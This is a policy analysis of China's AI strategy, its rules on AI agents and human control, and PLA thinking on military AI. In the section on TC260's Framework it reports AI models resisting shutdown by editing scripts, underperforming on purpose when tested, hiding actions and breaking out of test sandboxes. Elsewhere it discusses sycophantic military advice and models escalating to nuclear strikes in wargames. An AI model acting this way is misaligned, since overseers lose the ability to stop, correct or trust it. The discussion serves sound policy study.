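None of this commits the state, whose priorities overlap with the founders' but are not the same. Liang sees robots as the last step, while the Five-Year Plan and Xi's January list of future industries make embodied AI a priority now. DeepSeek's shortage of computing power is stronger evidence of the difference. Liang told investors that the company had the equivalent of about 20,000 high-end Nvidia chips, roughly a twentieth of what leading American labs use, and was 12 to 18 months behind them. If Beijing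 wanted above all to reach AGI first, an obvious move would be to take chips from weaker companies and give them to DeepSeek. There is no sign that it has done this.

The founders may still influence the state. One contributor to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* pointed out that nearly everyone in China who could explain frontier AI to the leadership also has a stake in the industry. If Liang or Tang came to believe that self-improving AI was close, officials would probably hear about it quickly.

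### Why most Chinese labs publish their models

Most leading Chinese labs release their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with enough hardware can then run or modify the model. American companies mostly keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access.

Labs lose less revenue than one might expect by giving their weights away, because large models need expensive hardware and most customers would rather pay the developer to run them. DeepSeek sets its prices to recover the cost of its hardware in about ten months, and according to the leaked transcript, these prices are low enough that outsiders can't make money by hosting the same model. Business customers paying for this access are DeepSeek's largest source of revenue, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*.

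Free models also win users abroad for companies that few people there knew or trusted. Graylin and colleagues report that the labs increasingly depend on foreign customers because Chinese customers pay little for text-based AI. Outside developers also improve the models at no cost to the labs. Liang has a less commercial reason as well. He told investors that openness was part of DeepSeek's purpose and that even its strongest models would stay open.

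American export controls probably strengthened these incentives. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, measured how often developers copied open language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub to modify them. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copying rose by 0.143 copies per project among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones. A developer who fears losing access to American technology has good reason to prefer a model that nobody can switch off. The study can't show that the controls caused the change, and developers' behavior is only indirect evidence of why labs publish open models. Chinese policy already favored open source before the controls.

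Beijing lets Chinese companies publish their best work for Americans to use, which would be strange if it believed that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the rest. Kristy Loke, writing with Graylin and colleagues, infers that Beijing rejects the idea that a lead of a few months could be decisive. But Beijing may allow this because a lab that is a year behind gives its rivals little by publishing, so openness doesn't show what Beijing would do if a Chinese model took the lead.

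*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times in July, described talks between Chinese officials and Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access. Anthropic's Mythos had added to the officials' concern. Yet lab leaders at the World AI Conference that month told Graylin that nobody had pressed them to stop publishing. Graylin suggested that the labs might not have been told, that officials might disagree among themselves, or that the plan might be narrower than it sounded.

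The October draft rules point to a narrower plan. They would add 23 AI technologies to China's export-control list. The controls would cover models trained on "important data" that have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Kimi K3 and one of Alibaba's models already have that many parameters. But open-source exports would get simplified procedures such as automatic licenses, and foreigners could keep using Chinese models online, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that six days after the draft came out, an account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad.

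The draft controls the transfer of weights but not online access, which makes some sense because a company can cut off an online customer, but nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. The rules will change little if officials approve nearly every release, but they would still give Beijing a legal way to hold back a model it considered too valuable or dangerous to share.

### Rival readings of Chinese intentions

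Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, argues that the story of a race with China comes mainly from the United States. In a 2025 article in The Wire China, he and Loke wrote that the real race to AGI was among American companies, which used the fear of a Chinese AGI to argue for energy projects and against regulation. They cited as evidence that most influential Chinese policy advisers doubted AGI was near, that China's leadership had not made it a national target, and that there was no sign of a Manhattan-style project.

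They still look right on the last point more than a year later. They also expected official support for open source to last, and it has, though it now comes with the new licensing rules. They were less accurate about relations between the state and business. They saw hopeful signs that Beijing was relaxing its control over private companies, but it has since restricted the travel of those companies' best engineers.

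Showing who started the race story also can't settle whether there is a race. The threat of a Chinese AGI could be real even though American companies gain from it. Ó hÉigeartaigh has accepted elsewhere, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, that AI might at some point let the leading country make its advantage permanent. If Chinese leaders came to believe this, they would have the same reason to race as anyone else.

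Chan's Brookings commentary gives examples to support its view that there are separate races in efficiency, adoption and physical products. On efficiency, Chinese labs store a model's numbers in less precise formats, which can halve the memory it needs. On adoption, Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. On physical products, Graylin's visit to the conference in Shanghai supports Chan, with some qualifications. More than 200 robotics companies exhibited there, but even Unitree, one of the strongest, still does about 80% of its assembly by hand, and software holds the industry back more than hardware does.

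Chan explains China's approach partly by necessity and partly by policy. This year's events suggest that necessity mattered more for the companies. As chips became easier to get, companies doubled their spending, and Alibaba announced plans for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters. Chinese labs are still good at efficiency, but they do not seem to prefer small models when they can build large ones.

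After DeepSeek's rise in early 2025, ChinaTalk, an American newsletter on Chinese technology, presented the disagreement as a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic". The Believer pointed to new investment, high-level meetings and a change in mood. The Skeptic answered that no senior official was known to expect AGI soon, that the government mostly talked about things like industrial automation, and that Chinese labs had far less money than American ones. ChinaTalk judged the Skeptic's case stronger but thought the question was misleading, because founders, investors and officials want different things.

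The state's stake in DeepSeek and the Five-Year Plan's phrase about exploring AGI have since strengthened the Believer's case. The Skeptic can still point to the lack of a central project and the funding gap. The two views can be reconciled if, as American Affairs suggests, Beijing has not yet chosen a single approach to AI and is letting several run at once. That seems to me the best description of the state's conduct, and it implies that the conduct could change.

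Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that the Chinese Communist Party would make extraordinary efforts once it "wakes up to AGI". He thought rapid gains in AI capability, soaring AI revenue and the early automation of software engineering would prompt this. He expected China to then build more data centers and power plants than the United States and steal the algorithms it lacked.

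Much of that has now happened in the United States, but China has not sprinted, and its AI build-out is 15% to 20% of the American level. Aschenbrenner also expected construction and electricity to limit the largest projects more than chips would, whereas Liang names computing power as the main constraint. Goldman Sachs analysts found in July that Chinese customers were slow to fill new data centers, partly because chips were scarce, according to UDN. American labs have accused Chinese labs of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers and is less serious than stealing algorithms or weights.

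Aschenbrenner's central claim is hard to disprove because it is conditional and has no date, so its supporters can say that the Party has not woken up yet. The best available test is Beijing's reaction to Mythos, the most alarming American model so far. Beijing discussed limits on foreign access, drafted export controls and tightened travel rules. These responses show that it takes frontier AI seriously, but they protect what Chinese companies already have and do little to help them build AGI faster.

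### Telling a race from heavy investment

In a race, each side's effort depends on what the other is doing and on a finish line that both believe exists. A country that is only investing heavily would continue at about the same pace if its rival stopped. Much of the evidence people cite for a race, such as rising budgets, founders' talk of AGI and travel limits, would appear in either case.

The clearest sign of a race would be the government gathering chips and researchers in one or two labs, instead of spreading them among cities and companies as it does now. A government in a hurry would also drop its limits on foreign chips and stop the release of the best models, and perhaps of the research behind them. It might set a date for reaching some level of AI ability.

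Another good test will be what happens when investors lose patience, which may be soon. Shares in Zhipu and MiniMax have fallen to roughly a tenth of their peaks, according to City News Service. If state banks and funds began paying for enormous training runs with no prospect of profit, that would be strong evidence of a race. If the weaker labs shrank or merged while state money kept flowing to chip factories, that would suggest Beijing still cares more about self-reliance than about a race.

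A secret project would hide some of these signs. China kept its nuclear weapons program classified in its early years. Irene Zhang of ChinaTalk argues that a model would be easier to hide than a mine or a factory, since outsiders can't see which chips a data center contains. Zhang put the chance that Beijing would lock away China's first Mythos-level model at 45%, while three colleagues put it between 10% and 20%. But China has few top AI researchers, they know one another, and many have worked or studied abroad. If a dozen of them stopped publishing and left their companies around the same time, people in the field would probably notice.

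## Rules on human control of AI in civilian systems

China's main policy on AI agents does not specify any civilian decisions that only a person may make. Regulators want users to have final control over what agents do, but they have left most of the details to later standards and the authorities in each sector. They also want agents to be widely used by next year, which puts pressure on any limits they eventually set.

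The CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued the policy on May 8, 2026, as *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*. It defines an agent as a system that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act on its own. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full English translation.

### Who decides under clause 6

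In clause 6, the regulators separate decisions reserved for the user, decisions that need the user's authorization, and decisions the agent may make alone. Users keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and have final authority over them, and agents must not go beyond what the user has authorized.

The clause gives no examples, so it is unclear whether the user or the agent should decide on paying a bill, approving a loan or shutting down a machine. Some commentary makes the guidelines sound stricter. Geopolitechs' own introduction describes the reserved decisions as actions that "must always remain under direct human control", but the clause lists none. A Reuters explainer, reprinted in NDTV's *Explained*, says the guidelines "require" developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behavior by agents. In the translation, that wording comes from a list of tools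 the regulators want someone to develop, with no deadline or penalty.

The user has the final say, but may not be the person the decision affects. If a bank uses an agent to screen loan applicants, the user is presumably the bank. The clause gives the applicant no right to have a person review the case, though other laws may.

### An agent on the power grid

Clause 18 encourages the use of agents in energy, including for "power dispatching". Dispatchers decide from minute to minute how much each power station should produce, so that supply matches demand. The table illustrates one way a grid company might apply clause 6, since the regulators provide no allocation themselves.

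| Decision | Possible examples on a grid | What the dispatcher does |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved for the user | Cutting off a district to save the rest of the grid; changing the agent's own limits | Decides, perhaps with the agent's analysis |
| Needs authorization | Starting a reserve power station; taking a line out of service for repairs | Approves or rejects the agent's proposal |
| Agent alone | Forecasting demand; small changes in output within set limits | Monitors, and can overrule or stop the agent |

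Suppose that on a hot afternoon the agent forecasts a power shortage by six o'clock. It raises output at the stations already running, as far as its limits allow. That isn't enough, so it proposes starting a reserve gas plant, and the dispatcher agrees. Then a major transmission line fails, and the only way to prevent a wider blackout is to cut off some customers. The agent can recommend which ones, but a person has to give the order.

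The last step is the difficult one because failures can spread through a grid in seconds. Grids already use automatic switches that disconnect faulty lines without human approval for this reason. A grid company could accept the delay of waiting for a person to decide, or it could authorize the agent in advance to cut off customers in defined emergencies. Clause 6 does not rule out advance authorization. The dispatcher's final say would then consist of setting the limits beforehand and stopping the agent afterwards, and stopping it would not restore power to customers already cut off.

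Other provisions would probably constrain such an agent more than clause 6 does. Under clause 11, the CAC and the sector's regulator decide which uses to permit in "sensitive sectors and key industries", and they can require companies to register and test agents and recall faulty ones. For entertainment and office work, companies mostly assess themselves. The regulators don't name the sensitive sectors, but the power grid is very likely one of them.

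The AI Safety Governance Framework, a separate document whose third version came out in September 2026, covers human approval for dangerous operations more clearly. According to the Korean news site OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, an appendix on agents recommends giving each one its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and having a person approve high-risk operations. It also recommends that operators cancel an agent's credentials and clear up any processes still running when retiring it. OhmyNews compares this to how an employer manages staff, from hiring to departure.

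### How binding the policy is

The Opinions are a policy document, not a law. Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners whose comments appear in *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, says they support the AI Plus plan. Wang thinks they mainly address governments, public institutions, state-owned enterprises and large platform companies, which now have rules for running pilots and deploying agents.

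The policy may therefore matter a good deal to some organizations and little to others. The managers of the state companies that run China's grid answer to the government, so they have strong reasons to follow the policy even without a legal penalty. A small company that sells a shopping agent has less reason to. The regulators also support mandatory standards for agents in fields such as healthcare, transport, media and public security, but their examples don't include energy.

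China has no comprehensive AI law, though Beijing confirmed in May that it was speeding up work on one, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Wang expects narrow laws on typical risks to come first.

### Loss of control in the AI Safety Governance Framework

The Opinions mention loss of control over agents as one of several security risks, and the AI Safety Governance Framework discusses it at much greater length. TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee, publishes the Framework each year under the CAC's guidance. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls TC260 China's most influential AI standards body and regards the 2025 version as a guide to how the country's technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risk. The Framework is guidance, but national standards and then industry rules can turn parts of it into requirements.

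The committee first described a loss-of-control scenario in 2024, when it said it could not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. In 2025 it added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence, which could "pose risks of competing with humanity for control", as translated in Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). It also adopted a new principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website linked this principle to threats to human survival. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, quoted in China Daily, called it a "major leap" that the core aim had moved from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control.

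The 2026 version came out on September 14, as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported, the day after Chen Yixin's article on AI and national security. It relies less on speculation about loss of control. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) states that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will outrun human foresight and control. A box then describes behavior already reported in AI models. Some refused to stop when users told them to, and changed or disabled the shutdown script to keep working. Others recognized that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done. Some broke out of isolated test environments into real outside systems to get better scores.

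According to Geopolitechs, Chinese experts commonly argue that Americans who fear runaway agents assume the agents would have unlimited resources and permissions. In practice, they say, people can restrict an agent's computing power, spending and access, and can switch it off. These controls are a reasonable defense against an agent that respects them, but the models in TC260's examples got around limits of this kind. A stop button is therefore useful to the grid company only if the agent cannot interfere with it.

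A Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, also got past the restrictions of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute in August, according to NDTV.

In the same passage on principles, the committee gives development and security equal weight and calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). It does not conclude that development should slow down. Its idea of safety is also broader than the one common among Western researchers. It counts foreign export controls, which could cut off China's supply of chips and software, as an inherent risk of AI. The same chapter covers models that deceive their testers. Anyone who takes both risks seriously has a safety reason to build a domestic AI industry faster.

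Other official bodies have given loss of control a lower priority. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under MIIT, ranked loss of control over AGI as "medium-low", according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. It judged the possible harm very high but unlikely in the near term, and recommended monitoring and technical preparation. The ranking predates most of this year's incidents, so the academy might rank the risk higher now.

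### The *Qiushi* article

In mid-November 2026, an article in *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. This was a stronger warning than Xi's call in July for AI to stay under human control, which did not describe what might happen otherwise. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan considers the article's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

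The article is weaker evidence of policy than this suggests. Readers disagree about whether it expresses a change in Party policy or only the journal's view, and it does not call for a slowdown. The Chinese phrase *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发) can mean "intelligence explosion", which usually refers to AI that improves itself so fast that people cannot keep up. It can also mean a looser "intelligence burst", which could be any rapid advance, and some Chinese readers take it that way. The translation matters less here than it did for *tongyong rengong zhineng* in the Five-Year Plan, because the article warns about human survival either way.

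Still, the warning in *Qiushi* gives officials who read the journal Party-approved language for a danger that many may have thought of as an American preoccupation. That would make a stricter policy easier to justify later, if the leadership wanted one.

### Pressure to deploy

The regulators who wrote the agent rules are also responsible for promoting the use of agents. A CAC official told the press that the Opinions were a way to carry out the AI Plus plan, which targets an adoption rate above 70% by 2027. Local governments have adopted the national targets, and the Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) includes the national goal of more than 90% by 2030. The Opinions set no comparable safety target, such as a maximum number of serious incidents.

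The 70% figure is a poor measure of how much authority agents will have, because it covers smart devices, agents and similar applications together. Someone with an AI assistant on a new phone might count, so China could reach the target with hardly any agents making important decisions. Industry has further to go, at least by a different measure. Just over 30% of larger manufacturers use AI, according to Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*.

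The 19 uses listed in the Opinions are a better guide to where the regulators want agents to do real work. They include scientific research, factories, farming, shopping, schools and hospitals. In transport, agents would help direct traffic, spot violations and manage emergencies. In finance, they would look for fraud and predict which borrowers will default. Clause 30 covers the courts, where agents would organize case files, review evidence and draft legal documents.

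The regulators' wording is more cautious for courts and government offices. They want to "develop" agents for power dispatching and financial risk, but only to "explore" agents for approving government applications and helping judges. They also describe the court and government agents as assistants. The tasks they list for the courts don't include deciding cases, but an agent that reviews the evidence and drafts the document could still greatly influence the outcome. A busy judge might accept most drafts without much thought, and the right to make the final decision doesn't ensure that the judge uses it carefully.

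The Opinions also include a principle of doing easy things before difficult ones, in Sinocism's translation. The CAC has been similarly careful with AI models in government offices. Its guidelines, which CSET translated as *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, encourage officials to use AI for paperwork, surveillance and forecasting, but warn them against adopting models indiscriminately. Under the guidelines, lower-level governments should use the same systems as the offices above them.

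### Whether concern about control means slowing down

Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said "Development is paramount" at a forum in Hong Kong in early December 2026, according to Free Press Journal, which cited the South China Morning Post. He was responding to the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, who wanted frontier AI to advance more slowly. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had also proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human help.

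Gao does favor limits on systems that might exceed their original design or rewrite their own goals, but would leave the rest of AI alone. This approach assumes that someone can identify these systems in time. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University dean who moderated the discussion, warned that frontier developers may not be able to tell beforehand that a new model is about to exceed its limits. Xue has elsewhere called loss of control the most concerning AI risk, according to Pekingnology. If Xue is right, a rule like Gao's would often take effect only after a model had exceeded its limits, unless companies slowed down enough to test for this beforehand.

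Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, also rejected a general slowdown at the forum. Gong wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace and pointed to civil aviation, which combines strict safety rules with constant innovation. The comparison partly weakens Gong's argument, since aircraft makers must prove a new design is safe before it carries passengers. Gong also called for mandatory reporting of AI incidents.

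Chinese officials have taken much the same position as Gao. Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026) reported that on September 15, a day after dismissing the American appeals, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun urged countries to "promptly strengthen safeguards" to stop AI from getting out of control. Guo also said Beijing puts equal emphasis on development and security. These goals are compatible if safeguards mean testing, permissions and emergency plans, which a country can introduce without slowing the training of its models.

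Companies have little reason to slow down on their own. Engineers at some top Chinese labs told Mint that they were still too far behind for an existential threat to feel close. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab suggested that people at American labs worry more because they may see more dangerous things. If so, Chinese caution will probably grow as Chinese models improve, but there is little sign of it so far. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". TC260 names self-improvement as something to watch, but neither the Opinions nor the Framework's principles forbid such work.

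Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has argued for a law that would let the State Council temporarily halt the development or use of particular high-risk AI technologies. Zhou rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later, but acknowledges that Chinese legal scholars disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law now.

A New York Times essay of November 23 predicted that China will eventually panic about AI and restrict its own companies, according to a hostile summary in Global Times, a Party-run newspaper. By that account, the essay argued that Americans who fear that slowing down would give China the lead should therefore be patient. Global Times replied that no "freak-out" was coming and that "that is simply not how China's governance works".

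Recent history does not support the newspaper's confidence. Beijing spent two years cracking down on its technology companies before ChatGPT appeared. In March 2025, three university students died in a crash while using the assisted-driving mode of a Xiaomi car. Regulators then slowed the approval of more advanced systems, even though carmakers had already begun preparing to mass-produce vehicles for them, according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026).

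But the essay's prediction goes well beyond this precedent. Regulators restricted one product after a visible accident but not the research behind it, and China still tests and deploys driverless cars more aggressively than any other country. Similarly, a serious failure by an AI agent in a bank or hospital would probably lead to tighter permissions and testing in that sector. Slowing frontier research would mean falling further behind the United States, and the leadership has given no sign that it would accept that. It might if it saw AI as a threat to its rule, or if Washington agreed to slow down too.

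If a clampdown comes, outsiders may not learn what prompted it. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* points out that Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. American law has no general requirement to tell the public either, but OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed several incidents voluntarily. Zhipu has removed from its website a list of software vulnerabilities that its model GLM-5.3 had found, and says it will publish new findings through state databases.

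## Human control of AI in the Chinese military

The Chinese military's public position is that commanders decide and AI assists them. Writers in its newspaper, *PLA Daily*, have repeated this for years, and Xi has agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The position does not rule out weapons that pick their own targets once a commander has launched them. It is harder to test than the civilian rules on AI agents, because the public evidence is mostly newspaper articles, purchasing documents and summit summaries.

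### What the military wants from AI

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) divides its modernization into three overlapping stages. Mechanization gave it modern vehicles, ships and aircraft, and informatization connected them with computer networks, satellites and precision weapons. Intelligentization means using AI and related technologies throughout the armed forces, which Chinese officers expect to lead to "intelligentized warfare". In 2017 Xi told the military to speed up this stage, and the last two five-year plans include it. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) noted that the PLA had published no official guidance on how it would fight such a war and had deliberately kept its definitions vague.

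In journal articles, Chinese officers and defense engineers say they want AI to combine data from satellites, drones and other sensors into one picture of the battlefield, suggest plans and help find targets. They expect this to shorten the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, so that Chinese forces can move before an enemy does. Many also expect swarms of drones to carry out strikes and machines to gradually replace people at the front.

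Purchasing requests are better evidence of what the PLA wants to buy. CSET researchers examined more than 9,000 public requests from 2023 and 2024, according to UDN. The PLA wanted software to support commanders' decisions, merge data from different sensors, and track people and vehicles near its bases. It also wanted tools for making deepfakes and finding an opponent's psychological weak points. Many of these systems may not work well or even exist yet.

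A few systems are further along. At a parade in September 2025, the military showed uncrewed aircraft meant to fly beside fighter jets and robot "wolves" that carry weapons or sensors. Early this year, PLA battalions tested a command tool built on a large language model, according to Chieh Chung, a researcher at a Taiwanese defense institute. The PLA says a mature version could serve as an AI chief of staff for frontline commanders.

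CW Pakistan, a technology magazine, described a related experiment in which researchers at the National University of Defense Technology tested a command AI against five military experts in a simulated beach landing, the kind of operation an invasion of Taiwan would require. The command team acted 43% faster with the AI, which recalled vital data with over 90% accuracy even under electronic jamming. These results measure speed and memory, not whether the decisions were good.

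Chieh thinks the PLA's drones can carry out single missions for the unit that controls them but cannot yet fight as large swarms. The PLA also has little recent combat experience, so it lacks much of the data that military AI needs for training. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, found that PLA researchers see AI-enabled command as the next step but a distant one. These researchers hope better simulations will train officers who have never fought a war and produce data for an eventual "command brain". Nouwens cautions that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far the PLA has brought AI into its current forces.

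### "Humans plan and AI executes"

*PLA Daily* published one of the clearest versions of the official line on December 31, 2024. According to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*, the article favored a model in which "humans plan and AI executes". Machines would analyze data and suggest actions, and commanders would make the final decisions. The article favored this model partly because people often cannot see how an AI system reached its answer, and because software cannot take responsibility for what it does.

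This position has hardly changed in two years. On December 3, 2026, a *PLA Daily* contributor described human judgment as irreplaceable in war because people can understand complicated situations, weigh values and bear ultimate responsibility. A month earlier, another contributor argued that AI makes the battlefield look more transparent but does not remove uncertainty, which becomes harder to notice at every link in the chain of command.

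"Humans plan and AI executes" permits more autonomy than it may seem to. In October, Li Jianping and Ji Fengzhu of the PLA's National Defense University wrote in *PLA Daily* about Russian attack drones whose operators only mark out an area of airspace and set limits. The drones then find and attack targets on their own. The formula would arguably allow this because a person planned the operation, even though no one approved the individual strikes. Li and Ji were describing foreign armies, but they treated this use of drones as part of a general shift from passing orders down level by level to letting groups of machines coordinate themselves.

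Military writers in many countries distinguish between a person "in the loop", who approves each action, a person "on the loop", who supervises and can step in, and a person "out of the loop", who does neither. *PLA Daily* articles discuss all three, and they generally recommend that commanders delegate limited autonomy while keeping the power to intervene. But if the enemy jams the link to a group of drones, the commander can no longer stop them, and the limits set before launch are the only human control left.

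Li and Ji also warned that as algorithms do more of the work of judging whether a strike succeeded, the harm from a mistake grows with the algorithms' speed. They wanted human review and a clear record of who was responsible.

### AI that flatters commanders

In June 2026 *PLA Daily* warned about AI sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users even when the users are wrong. Models learn this partly in training, from the ratings of people who like to hear that they are right. Liu reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* that the article called this a "severe threat" as the military relies more on automated systems. A model might shape its assessment to support a plan the commander has already chosen, and leave out the alternatives.

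Keeping a person in charge does not solve this problem, and may even hide it. A commander who hears only agreement still makes the final decision, but makes it badly. The article's remedies, as set out in AGC Communication News' *CINA. Allarmi sulla IA Sicofante in teatro di combattimento*, focused on the quality of advice. Before deployment, developers should train models not to flatter and test whether they stick to the facts under pressure. Command systems should have to show their main assumptions, the evidence against their conclusions and other possible courses of action. Staff should also compare the answers of several models and test plans in wargames against an opponent.

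Chinese specialists had similar doubts before chatbots became popular. Bresnick studied 59 journal articles from 2020 to 2022 in which Chinese defense experts discussed obstacles to military AI. Many worried that untrustworthy systems might hit friendly forces, kill civilians, or start or escalate a war. The experts were writing in Chinese for other specialists, so their concern is probably not just meant to impress foreigners. But an officer who thinks AI is unreliable may want to improve it and then trust it more. The same experts also saw AI as a chance to catch up with or overtake the American military.

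### An officer's view of war after AGI

*PLA Daily* has also printed one serious discussion of AGI, the full-page article *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), published on January 21, 2025. Rong and Hu both worked at the National Defense University, which trains the military's most senior commanders. Hu Xiaofeng, a professor who held the rank of major general, designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. The article avoids the translation problem that complicates the Five-Year Plan, because it uses the Latin letters "AGI" after the first mention, and an editor's note defines the term as human-level intelligence.

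Rong and Hu argued that AGI would do much more than improve existing weapons, mainly because it would speed up science and technology as a whole. They did not think it would make war less likely. Better intelligence might reduce miscalculation, but it could also make leaders overconfident. If AGI favored the attacker, each side would have a reason to strike first.

They saw no easy answer on who should control the weapons. Keeping the authority to fire with people would make AGI much less valuable as a deterrent, because the enemy would know that a slower human has to act, but handing it over would let machines decide who lives and dies. They cited wargaming research in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks, even from a neutral starting position. They asked whether people could supervise something more intelligent than themselves, and concluded that AI must remain under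 human control. But they also wanted the PLA to "boldly embrace" AGI and guard against a surprise attack by an enemy that had it first.

The article shows that some senior military thinkers took AGI seriously more than a year before the Five-Year Plan mentioned it. This matters because Ó hÉigeartaigh, who doubts that China has a central AGI effort, has acknowledged that he cannot see into its defense sector. But this was a single signed article with no visible follow-up, and later PLA writing on AI mostly dealt with practical matters such as procurement and the use of DeepSeek's models.

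### What 145,000 articles show

In *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, published on the website War on the Rocks, Lim (2026) examines more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026. About 57,000 of them deal with AI, command or Party control. Lim, who teaches international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, searched the full texts for combinations of Chinese keywords, and counted an article as supporting commanders' authority if it explicitly gave a person the final decision or the responsibility for it.

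| *PLA Daily* articles | 2018 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Say that a human commander has the final decision or responsibility | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |

The second number is small next to the first, at about 5% of AI articles in 2018 and 6% in 2025. Articles that link AI to command also roughly tripled, so most of the rise probably comes from the newspaper writing more about the subject. The safer conclusion is that growing enthusiasm for AI has not displaced the message about human control. Keyword counts also cannot show what officers believe. Lim treats them as evidence of what the institution is willing to print, since everything in the newspaper needs approval.

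Lim argues that purges of commanders and trust in machines go together, because Xi distrusts the generals and hopes that AI can make up for their loss. *PLA Daily*, however, insists that experienced commanders are irreplaceable. On January 24, 2026, the defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two members of the Central Military Commission with much operational experience. By August, Liu's old post as chief of the Joint Staff Department was vacant for the first time since the Cultural Revolution. By one estimate, only about a fifth of the military's key leadership posts had permanent holders.

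The counts do not establish this, since they show the newspaper rejecting the idea that machines can replace commanders. Lim infers Xi's hopes from other evidence, some of it from CSET's Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, who argued in *Foreign Affairs* that China's leaders may turn to AI because they do not fully trust the chain of command or a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. That is plausible, but Xi was already pressing for intelligentization in 2017, long before the current commission lost its members, so the military would probably be buying much the same systems without the purges.

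### The Party's control of the army

The PLA's basic political rule is the Party's absolute leadership over the armed forces. AI could strengthen that control because software can't be bribed or drawn into factions, and a system that gave Beijing a direct view of the battlefield would make Xi less dependent on generals. Nouwens thinks the leadership could seek AI-enabled command to bypass disloyal officers if corruption continues in the senior ranks.

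Handing decisions to software would also weaken some of the Party's usual methods of control, because it cannot choose, promote and punish a model as it does an officer. If a model recommended a disastrous attack, investigators might not be able to find out why. The engineers who set the model's goals and choose its data would gain influence over military decisions without holding a command. The Party would therefore have a reason to keep a person in charge even if AI became perfectly safe.

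*PLA Daily* rarely makes this argument openly. Lim found that articles defending human command used operational language more than 20 times as often as language about Party control. They usually argue that nobody can hold a machine responsible for a war. Lim warns against reading too much into the ratio, because officers who defend the commander's role may also be defending their own profession against political interference.

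The purges could make military AI worse as well as more attractive. An officer who has seen superiors disappear has good reason to exaggerate a unit's readiness. Software that uses readiness reports, supply records and personnel files to advise commanders would then learn from false information. The military knows false reporting happens, since regulations issued at the end of 2025 warn against "fabricated training results". *PLA Daily* has discussed bad AI training data in about 340 articles, by Lim's count, but none of the articles Lim searched connects it to false reporting. Military writers may not have noticed the connection, or they may not dare to blame Xi's campaign in print.

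This mostly affects systems that depend on human reports. A model that finds ships in satellite images is much less affected, because the images don't come from frightened officers. The weakness is greatest in decision support, where Xi's distrust of his commanders gives him the strongest reason to want AI. If the model also tends to give flattering answers, senior leaders could find its errors very hard to notice.

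### Two summit promises

Xi has discussed human control of military AI with two American presidents. In Lima in November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that China's official summary included the same point. This was the first such step by the two countries and is still the only specific promise on military AI in both governments' accounts.

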